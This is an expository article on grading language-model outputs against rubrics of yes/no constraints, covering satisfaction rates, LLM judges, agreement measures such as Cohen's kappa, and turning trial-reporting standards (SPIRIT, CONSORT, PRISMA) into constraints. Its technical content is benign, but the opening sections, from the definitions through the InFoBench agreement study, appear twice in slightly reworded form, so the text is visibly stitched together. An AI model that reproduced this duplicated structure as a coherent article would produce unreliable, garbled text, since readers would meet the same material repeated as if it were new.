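# Rubric-based evaluation of language model outputs: average constraint satisfaction, LLM judges and early stopping

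## What grading by constraints is

Grading by constraints is a method of evaluating text, mostly text written by a large language model (LLM). The evaluator lists the separate requirements a good text of its kind must meet, checks the text against each one, and reports the share it meets. A second language model usually does the checking, because human readers are slow and expensive, and a simple program can't check the many requirements that depend on what the text means.

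A *constraint* is a requirement that a text either meets or does not meet. The *rubric* is the full list of constraints, together with any weights assigned to them. The *LLM judge* is the model that checks the text, and a *verdict* is its decision on one constraint for one text. Most verdicts are "met" or "not met", but some systems allow others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for this kind of grading, lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a constraint when the text gives too little information. A judge may also be allowed to mark a constraint as not applicable.

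The *satisfaction rate* is the number of constraints met divided by the number that apply. If *k* constraints apply, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the text meets constraint *j* and 0 when it does not, then

satisfaction rate = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *k*

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, provides a typical example. One of its instructions is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half positive and half negative, each with a numbered label, and then a two-sentence summary. *InFoBench* splits this instruction into eight yes/no questions, one of which is whether every review is a single sentence long. If one review runs to two sentences, the answer is no. A text that fails only that question scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

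The field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Researchers also call a constraint a criterion, a rubric item or a checklist item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" for a single requirement, while *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, uses it for the whole set.

### How it differs from other ways of grading

The most familiar alternative is a single overall grade. On the five-point scale that Qin and colleagues used for comparison, a 4 means the response is mostly accurate and complete but may have slight errors or omit minor details. Two responses can both get a 4 for unrelated faults, and a reader can't tell from the grade what those faults were.

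A grader can also read two texts side by side and pick the better one. This ranks the texts but doesn't show how good either is, since both may be poor. It also becomes laborious when there are many systems to compare. Qin and colleagues point out that comparing every pair requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of systems.

A computer program can check some rules, such as a word limit or a required keyword. These rules closely resemble constraints, and many rubrics contain a few. The program needs no judge and returns the same answer every time, but it can only test what somebody knows how to code.

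LLM judges are often used for the first two methods as well, giving overall grades or choosing between two texts. *The Rules of the Game* distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which applies it. Grading by constraints differs from the other methods because the evaluator fixes the standard in advance, item by item, and keeps a verdict on each item.

### Where the method came from

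Teachers used rubrics long before computer scientists did. In education, a rubric is a scoring guide that lists the aspects of a piece of work that count and describes weaker and stronger performance on each, often at four or five levels. Teachers give one grade for the whole piece with a holistic rubric and a separate grade for each aspect with an analytic rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, adds a third type, the atomic rubric, in which each entry is a yes-or-no proposition. A list of constraints is a rubric of this third type, though a strict educator would call it a checklist because it has no levels of performance.

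*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an influential early benchmark that grades language models by constraints without using a judge. It has 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing at least a given number of words, mentioning a keyword three times or using no commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction on only 76.9% of prompts. For a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. Each model's two figures come from the same verdicts and differ only in how those verdicts are combined.

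Even these simple checks sometimes gave the wrong result. A model that has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the formatting marks then cause an exact match to fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second, looser count, which accepts a response if it passes after the program strips such marks or drops the first or last line. This looser count can wrongly accept a response, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its opening line is removed. Such adjustments don't help with an instruction to write in a funny tone, which Zhou and colleagues cite as an example of an unclear standard.

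InFoBench appeared two months later, in January 2024, and replaced the program with a judge that reads the output. Qin and colleagues wrote 2,250 yes/no questions for 500 instructions and used GPT-4 to answer them for the full benchmark. Their measure, the "decomposed requirements following ratio", is the satisfaction rate over the whole benchmark, calculated as the number of yes answers divided by the total number of questions.

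They also tested whether splitting a judgement into questions makes it more reliable. Three specialists graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with the five-point overall scale and then with the questions. Each specialist's grades imply which of any two responses to the same instruction is better, or that they tie. The specialists' agreement on these comparisons was 0.28 with overall grades and 0.53 with questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample of 50 instructions is small. The specialists also always answered the questions second, after they had already read the responses, which may explain part of the improvement. I would be surprised if it explained all of it, because the agreement score nearly doubled.

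## What grading by constraints is

Grading by constraints is a method of evaluating text, mostly the output of large language models (LLMs). The evaluator lists the separate requirements a good text of its kind must meet, checks the text against each one, and reports the share it meets. A second LLM usually does the checking, because human readers are slow and expensive, and simple programs can't check the many requirements that depend on the text's meaning.

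A *constraint* is a requirement that a given text either meets or does not. The *rubric* is the whole list of constraints, together with any weights on them. The *LLM judge* is the model that checks the text, and its decision on one constraint for one text is a *verdict*. Most verdicts are "met" or "not met", but some systems allow others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for this kind of grading, lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a constraint when the text gives too little information. A judge may also be allowed to mark a constraint as not applicable.

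The *satisfaction rate* is the number of constraints met divided by the number that apply. If *k* constraints apply, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the text meets constraint *j* and 0 when it does not, then

satisfaction rate = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *k*

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, contains a typical example. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half positive and half negative, each with a numbered label, followed by a two-sentence summary. *InFoBench* breaks this instruction into eight yes/no questions, one of which is whether every review is a single sentence long. If one review has two sentences, the answer is no. A text that fails only that question scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

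Researchers also call a constraint a criterion, a rubric item or a checklist item, and they use "rubric" in different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single requirement, while *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, uses it for the whole set of requirements.

### How it differs from other ways of grading

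The most familiar alternative to grading by constraints is a single overall grade. On the five-point scale that Qin and colleagues used for comparison, a 4 means the response is mostly accurate and complete but may have slight errors or leave out minor details. Two responses can both get a 4 for unrelated faults, and readers can't tell from the grade what those faults were.

A grader can also read two texts side by side and pick the better one. This ranks the texts but doesn't show how good each one is, since the better of two poor texts still wins. It also becomes laborious with many systems because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems.

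A computer program can check some rules, such as a word limit or a required keyword. These rules closely resemble constraints, and a rubric may well contain a few of them. The program needs no judge and gives the same answer every time, but it can only test what somebody knows how to code.

An LLM judge can also work without constraints, by giving an overall grade or choosing between two texts. *The Rules of the Game* distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which is whoever applies it. In grading by constraints, the evaluator sets the standard in advance as a list of items and records a verdict on each one.

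### Where the method came from

Teachers used rubrics long before computer scientists did. In education, a rubric is a scoring guide that names the aspects of a piece of work that count and describes weaker and stronger performance on each, often at four or five levels. A holistic rubric gives one grade for the whole piece, while an analytic rubric gives a separate grade for each aspect. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a third type, the atomic rubric, in which every entry is a yes-or-no proposition. Constraints are entries of this kind. A strict educator would call a list of them a checklist, because it has no levels of performance.

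*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early benchmark that grades language models by constraints without using a judge. It has 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing at least a given number of words, mentioning a keyword three times or using no commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in the prompt on only 76.9% of prompts. For a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. Both figures for each model come from the same verdicts, so the way an evaluator combines verdicts visibly affects the score.

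Even these simple checks sometimes gave wrong results. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser count, which accepts a response if it passes after the program removes such marks or drops the first or last line. But this count can wrongly pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing the opening line may bring it under the limit. Such adjustments don't help with an instruction to write in a funny tone, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a case where the standard itself is unclear.

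InFoBench appeared two months later, in January 2024, and used a language model instead of a program to check responses. Qin and colleagues assembled 500 instructions, broke them into 2,250 yes/no questions, and had GPT-4 answer the questions for the full benchmark. Their measure, the "decomposed requirements following ratio", is the satisfaction rate over the whole benchmark, calculated as the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions.

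They also tested whether splitting a judgement into questions makes it more reliable. Three specialists graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with the five-point overall scale and then with the questions. The test measured how often the specialists' grades agreed on which of two responses to the same instruction was better, or whether they tied. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 with overall grades and 0.53 with questions. The sample was small, and the specialists had already read the responses once when they answered the questions. That earlier reading may explain part of the gain, though probably not a near doubling.

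GPT-4's answers matched the specialists' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. The specialists took 24 hours on those 50 instructions and cost about $1,416, while GPT-4 took an hour and cost $19.40.

Peng and colleagues describe rubric-based scoring as widely used. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, notes their use in flagship benchmarks and, increasingly, in training. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, attributes this to the limits of older metrics, which match an answer's wording against a reference and are of little use for long, complex documents. These are practitioners' impressions, but Chen and colleagues come closer to a count with a table of 28 representative rubric-based benchmarks, all from 2025 or 2026. The largest, HealthBench, has 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 medical conversations.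 Chen and colleagues class ten of the 28 as atomic, the strict yes/no form, and seventeen as analytic.

### Measuring whether a judge is right

GPT-4's 89% accuracy as a judge is hard to interpret on its own because capable models meet most requirements. By GPT-4's verdicts, the best model in InFoBench met 89.4% of them. If those verdicts were correct, a judge that ignored the text and always answered "met" would also have been right about 89% of the time on that model's outputs.

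Suppose that experts and an LLM judge each give verdicts on the same 100 constraints, and that the experts' verdicts are the correct ones. The counts might look like this:

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| **Judge: not met** | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 76 + 12 = 88 verdicts, or 88%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly met constraints that the judge marks as met, here 76 of 80, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of truly unmet constraints that it marks as unmet, here 12 of 20, or 60%. This judge rarely marks a met constraint as unmet, but it marks two in every five unmet constraints as met, which the 88% agreement doesn't show.

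*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 77.5%. It gives met and unmet constraints equal weight regardless of how many there are of each, so a judge can't raise its score just by favoring the more common answer. A judge that always answers "met" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck in another way. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two graders would reach if each handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions:

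κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the table, the judge marks 84% of constraints "met" and the experts mark 80%. By chance, they would both mark 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of constraints "met" and 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% "not met", so *p*ₑ is 70.4%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart-rate recordings into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Their raw agreement is lower than in the table above, but kappa is higher, at 0.69, because they use the two labels more evenly and would agree on only 52% by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, so a value of 0.69 means that the two obstetricians disagree 0.31 times as often as they would by chance.

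Kappa is suited to comparing two graders when neither can be assumed correct. Balanced accuracy needs a set of correct answers, and for most constraints those come from people who do not fully agree. Peng and colleagues discarded ambiguous constraints, trained their annotators, and had two groups label the remaining 2,458 cases independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. After settling the disputed cases, Peng and colleagues scored 18 LLM judges against the final labels. On long research reports, the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, scored 51.6%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

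### Two protocols with the same score

In a trial protocol, researchers set out before the trial begins what they will do and how they will analyse the results. SPIRIT is the standard for protocols of randomised trials, in which chance decides which participants receive which treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, a checklist of 34 items that every protocol should address as a minimum.

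Suppose a language model has written two protocols, A and B, for the same trial, and an evaluator grades both on ten constraints adapted from SPIRIT. Assume for now that every verdict is correct.

| Constraint | What the protocol must state | SPIRIT item | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Primary outcome | The main result the trial will measure, and when | 16 | met | met |
| C2 Sample size | How the team arrived at the number of participants | 19 | met | met |
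| C3 Random sequence | Who generates the random order of assignments, and how | 21a | met | met |
| C4 Allocation concealment | What hides each assignment until the moment it takes effect | 22 | **not met** | met |
| C5 Blinding | Who will not know the assignments afterwards, how, and when the team may reveal them | 24a–c | met | **not met** |
| C6 Eligibility | Who may take part | 14a | met | **not met** |
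| C7 Primary analysis | The statistical method for the primary outcome | 27a | met | met |
| C8 Missing data | How the analysis will handle missing data | 27c | **not met** | met |
| C9 Harms | How the team will define and assess harms | 17 | **not met** | met |
| C10 Data sharing | Where and how others can obtain the data and code | 6 | met | **not met** |

Allocation concealment and blinding are easy to confuse. Before assignment, concealment keeps the staff who enrol patients from foreseeing which treatment the next one will get, so they can't steer sicker patients towards one group. Once patients are assigned, blinding keeps them, their doctors or the assessors from knowing who received which treatment.

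Each protocol meets seven of the ten constraints, a satisfaction rate of 70%, but they agree on only four constraints and differ on the other six. A reader of protocol A cannot tell whether staff could tamper with the assignments, what will happen to the results of patients who drop out, or how harm from the treatment will be detected. Protocol B covers all of that but leaves out whom the trial is for, who will be blind to the treatment, and whether outsiders will see the data. A statistician, a doctor deciding whether to enrol a patient and an ethics committee might each rank the two differently, or might send both back, so the shared score of 70% does not show whether A and B are equally good.

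## Turning a methodological standard into constraints

SPIRIT is a *methodological standard*, a published statement of what a particular kind of work must contain or do to be sound. The ten constraints in the example above compress SPIRIT items into a few words each. A trial statistician could grade a protocol with them, but an LLM judge needs more guidance to give consistent verdicts. For example, "What hides each assignment until the moment it takes effect" doesn't specify whether the words "sealed envelopes" are enough. Anyone who turns a methodological standard into a rubric has to settle questions like this for every item.

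### From the standard to a list

The evaluator first chooses the standard, and the version of it, that fits the document. SPIRIT applies to the plan for a randomised trial, CONSORT to the report of a finished one, and PRISMA to a systematic review, which collects and assesses the studies on a question. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a 30-item checklist for authors to use instead of the 2010 version. Unusual trial designs have their own extensions. For instance, the *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials conducted using cohorts* changes the example in the item on allocation concealment from numbered containers to a random sequence embedded in a database. A judge that treated the original example as a requirement could fail a report of such a trial for not mentioning containers.

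Starting from a published standard avoids some argument about which constraints to include. For the 2025 revision of CONSORT, 317 people rated proposed changes in the first round of an online survey, and 30 experts later discussed the results over two days. But such standards are written for readers who know trials, and many items contain several requirements. SPIRIT item 16, on outcomes, covers the variable the team will measure (such as systolic blood pressure), the metric (such as change from baseline), the method of summarising it across patients, and the time point. If a protocol gives only three of these details, neither "met" nor "not met" is clearly right. The evaluator can write four separate constraints, or one that explicitly requires all four details.

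Some items apply only to some trials. SPIRIT's items on how blinding will work begin with "If blinded", which the evaluator can turn into a condition for the judge to check: "Applies if the protocol says that anyone will be blinded." Loose conditions distort the score. If a protocol meets seven of ten constraints and the judge wrongly marks one of the other three as not applicable, the satisfaction rate rises from 7/10 (70%) to 7/9 (78%).

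The evaluator then writes down what counts as meeting each item. The main standards have long companion documents that help with this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) gives at least one passage from a real protocol for each item, the reasons for the item, and a short list of key elements. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* provides similar material for trial reports. The key elements are often closer to a usable constraint than the item itself.

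Splitting items or combining two standards can produce duplicates. Two constraints are duplicates if every text that meets one also meets the other, and a rubric that keeps both penalises the same fault twice. Software can find duplicates with nearly identical wording, but it is less reliable when the wording differs. The last step is to try the list on real texts, including some that ought to fail.

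### Allocation concealment, from item to constraint

SPIRIT item 22 covers the mechanism that puts the random sequence into practice, with a central computer or opaque, sealed containers as examples, and any steps to hide the sequence until assignment. A hurried first draft of a constraint might read:

> The protocol describes adequate randomisation and allocation concealment, in line with SPIRIT item 22.

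This draft combines two requirements, so there is no right verdict for a protocol that explains how a computer will generate the random order but doesn't say who can see it. It also doesn't define "adequate", relies on the judge's memory of item 22, and doesn't warn about passages that look relevant but aren't, such as a description of who will be blinded after assignment.

To repair it, the evaluator can start from the one key element that Hróbjartsson and colleagues list for item 22, which is how the people enrolling participants will be kept unaware of the next assignment. They add that a protocol should give enough detail for readers to assess whether the mechanism is adequate. For example, a recruiter can hold a thin envelope up to the light, or open it and reseal it. One of the model passages for this item is a single sentence promising sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes.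 If it promised only "sealed envelopes", readers would not know whether a recruiter could see through them.

The evaluator must also decide when the constraint applies. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a guide for trials of social and psychological interventions, notes that allocation concealment is always possible, even when blinding is not. A judge should therefore never mark the allocation concealment constraint as not applicable to a randomised trial.

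Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, use a convenient layout with four parts: when a criterion applies, what it requires, where its boundaries with similar criteria lie, and examples. In that layout, the finished constraint might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Every protocol for a randomised trial. Never mark as not applicable. |
| Requirement | The protocol states how each assignment will reach the staff who enrol participants, in enough detail for a reader to tell whether those staff could learn it in advance. |
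| Not enough on its own | How the team will generate the random order; who will be blinded after assignment; a bare statement that allocation will be concealed; envelopes, with no word on whether they are opaque and sealed. |
| Examples that meet it | A central web service that reveals each assignment only after enrolment; sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. |

The evaluator can now test the constraint with a procedure from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark with 10 to 40 constraints for each prompt. The person who wrote the constraint grades a text by hand and checks that the judge agrees. They then edit the text so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. Here, deleting the word "opaque" from a protocol that relies on envelopes should change the verdict from "met" to "not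 met". Deleting the sentence about the web service while keeping a sentence about computer-generated random numbers should do the same.

Mehta and colleagues describe a constraint that failed such a test. It required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The judge's verdict matched the author's once the constraint specified poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

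### The wording rules and their costs

The usual advice is to test one requirement per constraint, because a single requirement is easier to judge and a "not met" verdict then shows exactly what is missing. Mehta and colleagues argue that this can go too far, and recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting a requirement only into the smallest units that are still meaningful.

If an evaluator splits the envelope example into three constraints (numbered, opaque and sealed), a protocol with numbered, sealed envelopes of thin white paper meets two of them, even though recruiters could read every assignment. A protocol with a secure web service meets none, because it has no envelopes. Splitting also triples the influence of concealment on an unweighted average. If the evaluator keeps the constraint whole, the verdict doesn't show which detail was missing, so the evaluator may want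 the judge to give a reason as well.

Each constraint should also make sense by itself. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, gives its judge only the response and one criterion. Such a judge can't assess "The protocol uses the outcome from the request" without the request, so the constraint has to name the outcome. This makes constraints longer and more repetitive, and if the task changes, the rubric's author may have to edit many of them.

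A related rule is that the judge shouldn't need outside facts. Mehta and colleagues put the answer into factual constraints so that the judge can check the response against it instead of recalling it. An author could replace "The sample size is correct" with "The protocol gives a sample size of 128, with 64 in each group". This only works if the author knows the right answer and there is only one. A protocol that allows for patients dropping out would reasonably give a sample size above 128 and fail the constraint. Tkachenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they used experts' reference answers to find flaws in other responses. The resulting constraints made requirements of the expert's incidental choices, which risked penalising valid alternatives.

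Mehta and colleagues also warn against reading requests too literally. Their example is a user who wants to improve their Spanish and fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric that rewards beginners' vocabulary lists matches the words "improve my Spanish" but misses what this user needs. Their rubric writers therefore read several responses and restate the user's purpose before writing any constraints. When the constraints come from a standard, its companion document states the purpose. Concealment, for example, is meant to stop foreknowledge from influencing who joins the trial, and a constraint based on that purpose covers envelopes, web services and telephone lines.

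### Keeping only constraints that judges agree on

Testing each constraint by hand takes time, so Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work for *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations. They used a language model to extract constraints from real chatbot conversations, then paired each constraint with 100 tasks. Four small models wrote responses meant to follow the constraint, and three larger models judged them. The researchers kept a constraint only if all three judges agreed on at least 70% of the tasks. This filter removes subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response."

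Of two other filters, one removed constraints that suit few tasks, and the other removed constraints that models usually satisfy without instruction. After all the filtering, 1,446 constraints remained. An evaluator working from a methodological standard has little reason to use the second filter. For example, a trial protocol must state who may take part, even if every model already includes this.

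The agreement filter is weaker than it may appear. If each judge ignored the text and answered "met" at random 90% of the time, all three would still agree in 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of cases, which is enough to pass. Responses written to follow a constraint will often follow it, so high agreement may partly reflect a shortage of failures. Judges can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. A better filter for a standard would include many texts that fail and measure agreement on those separately.

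Canaverde and colleagues checked their judges against responses that stronger models had written to satisfy or violate a constraint. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they chose for their main experiments, recognised 98.8% of the violations but 88.3% of the responses that satisfied the constraint. Studies of medical reporting standards mostly find that violations are harder to recognise, probably because a deliberate violation of a style rule is easy to see, while no single passage in a long article shows that something was left out.

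### Checking trial reports against CONSORT

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCTBench, a dataset built from 150 trial reports in 83 journals. Two methodologists independently graded each report on the 37 sub-items of CONSORT 2010, and a senior methodologist settled disagreements. Of the resulting 5,550 labels, 69.7% were compliant, about 15% non-compliant and about 15% not applicable.

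Sixteen language models then did the same task without worked examples. Each model read the text of a report, without its figures and tables, and listed only the items it considered non-compliant or not applicable. Any item a model overlooked therefore counted as compliant, which may have made the models look more lenient than if they had judged every item explicitly.

Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the experts on 80.6% of items, but always answering "compliant" would have matched them on 69.7%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.280 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.282 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest of the sixteen models. GPT-4o scored 0.097, and two Llama 4 models scored slightly below zero.

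The accuracy and kappa reported for Gemini-2.5-Flash can't both come from one pooled table of all 5,550 items. Experts labelled 69.7% of items compliant, so chance agreement can't exceed 69.7%, and an accuracy of 80.6% would imply a kappa of at least (0.806 − 0.697) / (1 − 0.697), or 0.36. He and colleagues may have calculated kappa for each item or report and then averaged the results. The scores for the separate labels are easier to interpret.

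These scores use F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "non-compliant", *precision* is the share of the model's non-compliant labels that the experts agreed with, and *recall* is the share of the experts' non-compliant items that the model also labeled non-compliant. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A program that always answers "compliant" has a precision of 69.7% and a recall of 100% on the label "compliant", which gives an F1 of 0.82.

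| Experts' label | Items | F1 if the answer is always "compliant" | F1 of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 3,868 | 0.82 | 0.887 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| Non-compliant | 847 | 0 | 0.385 (GPT-5 mini, the highest) |
| Not applicable | 835 | 0 | 0.579 (GPT-5, the highest) |

The models barely beat the constant answer on compliant items, and they did badly on the omissions that a checker is meant to find. Newer models may do better, but the kinds of mistake these older models made are still useful to anyone writing constraints.

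The models' most common systematic mistake was to treat "not reported" as "not applicable". When a report didn't mention any changes to the trial's methods, they often concluded that the item on changes didn't apply. He and colleagues count this as wrong because the omission is itself a failure of reporting. However, the standard's wording can be confusing. The 2010 item on interim analyses, which are done while a trial is still running, begins with "When applicable", and a report that never mentions them doesn't show whether there were any. A constraint can remove the doubt by requiring the report to state whether the team carried out interim analyses, so that a report that doesn't mention them is marked "not met". Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to report in this way, acknowledging when they did not do something.

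Models also frequently cited a description of how the random sequence was generated as evidence of allocation concealment. The "not enough on its own" row in the finished constraint is meant to rule out this error. The error matters in practice because the experts found concealment inadequately reported in 62% of the trials. Several judges could make the same mistake, so a filter based only on agreement could miss it.

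### Checking systematic reviews against PRISMA

In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) assembled 108 systematic reviews that were shareable under their licences, 40 from emergency medicine and 68 from rehabilitation. Human graders had already checked these reviews against PRISMA's 12 items for the abstract and 41 for the main text. The median review met 5 of the abstract items and 28 of the main-text items.

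The shared dataset contains 108 reviews, but most of the accuracy figures come from much smaller samples. Kataoka and colleagues used five emergency medicine reviews to choose settings and another ten to compare ten models. They then tested twelve models on ten rehabilitation reviews. Finally, they ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on all 120 reviews in the original rehabilitation collection, including 52 whose licences did not allow sharing.

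The study first tested whether the models needed to be given the checklist. Their average accuracy was 45.2% without it and about 79% with it, and presenting it as plain text or in one of three structured formats made almost no difference. PRISMA was presumably in the models' training data, so the gap is good evidence for writing out the requirement instead of referring to "PRISMA item 13c".

With the checklist, accuracy on the ten emergency medicine reviews ranged from 70.6% for GPT-4o to 82.8% for Grok-4-fast. The models differed more in the kinds of errors they made than in overall accuracy. GPT-4o correctly identified 97.3% of the items that the reviews reported but only 33.9% of those they didn't, while GPT-5 identified 77.2% and 85.7% respectively. An editor looking for omissions would probably prefer GPT-5, even though it would raise more false alarms. Accuracy on the ten rehabilitation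 reviews ranged similarly, from 68.5% to 83.0%.

On the full set of 120 reviews, Qwen3-Max had an accuracy of 78.2%, a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%. These figures imply that the reviews met about 63% of the items, so answering "reported" every time would have been about 63% accurate. Qwen3-Max did better than that, but it marked as "reported" about half of the items that the human graders had found missing.

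Qwen3-Max's errors were concentrated in particular items. According to the human graders, 92 reviews failed to describe their methods for tabulating or displaying results, but the model accepted all 92. It made the opposite mistake with amendments to the review's protocol, missing 50 of the 58 cases where the graders found them reported. Careless reading would produce more scattered errors, so these results suggest that the model and the human graders understood the items differently. Clearer boundaries and examples might fix that. Evaluators should therefore examine errors constraint by constraint before attributing them to the judge.

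### Reporting a method and using it soundly

CONSORT and SPIRIT set out what researchers should report, but they don't assess whether the methods are good. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT 2025 is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and Hróbjartsson and colleagues write that SPIRIT is not intended to prescribe how to design a trial.

A protocol can satisfy a reporting item without following the recommended practice. SPIRIT item 23, for example, covers whether the people who enrol participants will have access to the random sequence. Investigators can satisfy it by stating openly that these people will have access, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise separating the people who create and conceal the sequence from those who put it into practice. One of their examples of good reporting for this item comes from a trial where that separation is incomplete,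 because the principal investigator generates the sequence and also alerts staff to possible patients.

An evaluator who cares about soundness has to write a separate constraint for it. For allocation concealment, it could be: "Under the arrangement that the protocol describes, the staff who enrol participants cannot learn the next assignment in advance." The two constraints give different verdicts on the same text:

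| What the protocol says | Reporting constraint | Soundness constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A central web service reveals each assignment after enrolment. | met | met |
| The nurse who enrols patients will hold the list of assignments. | met | not met |
| Allocation will be concealed. | not met | cannot assess |

A strict grader might fail the second protocol on reporting as well, because it doesn't explain how the nurse will stay unaware of the assignments. Under the wording in the worked example, the protocol gets credit for candour instead. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to make it before grading begins.

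Soundness constraints are harder to write because they depend on the particular trial and often need expert judgement. Reporting is still somewhat connected to soundness. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment tended to exaggerate treatment effects, and readers can't detect a weak method that a report never describes. But a model can raise its score on a reporting rubric by adding a sentence about concealment envelopes, and that isn't evidence that it designs better trials.

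### Constraints written by experts and by models

Expert-written constraints take a lot of work. For ComplexConstraints, one expert wrote each prompt and a reference response, an author then wrote constraints against that response, a second expert reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The public benchmark contains 1,559 constraints for just 75 prompts. A language model can draft a list of constraints in seconds from a task, a standard or a collection of research papers.

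An unrefined rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the task alone. When it saw sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. Accuracy reached 73.3% after Shen and colleagues repeatedly split broad constraints, removed those that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's answers, and reduced the influence of constraints that tended to produce the same verdicts.

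Rubricon follows a similar approach in three stages. It first generates five draft rubrics for a task and tests them on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each constraint, it calculates

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

If four of five strong answers pass a constraint and one of three weak answers does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. If every answer passes, the edge is 0 and the constraint doesn't help separate the two models. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

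Rubricon then adds constraints, some from the rejected drafts and others to cover explicit task requirements that the chosen draft missed. It also generates deliberately poor answers and has a reviewing model list their defects. At the end of this stage, a model writes an answer intended to satisfy the whole rubric, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric looks for anything missing. Any relevant gap becomes a new constraint. An evaluator working by hand could use this check too, since the gaps in a text that scores perfectly show what the rubric lacks.

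Finally, Rubricon removes a constraint if its edge is below −0.10, meaning that the weaker model passes it noticeably more often, or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it.

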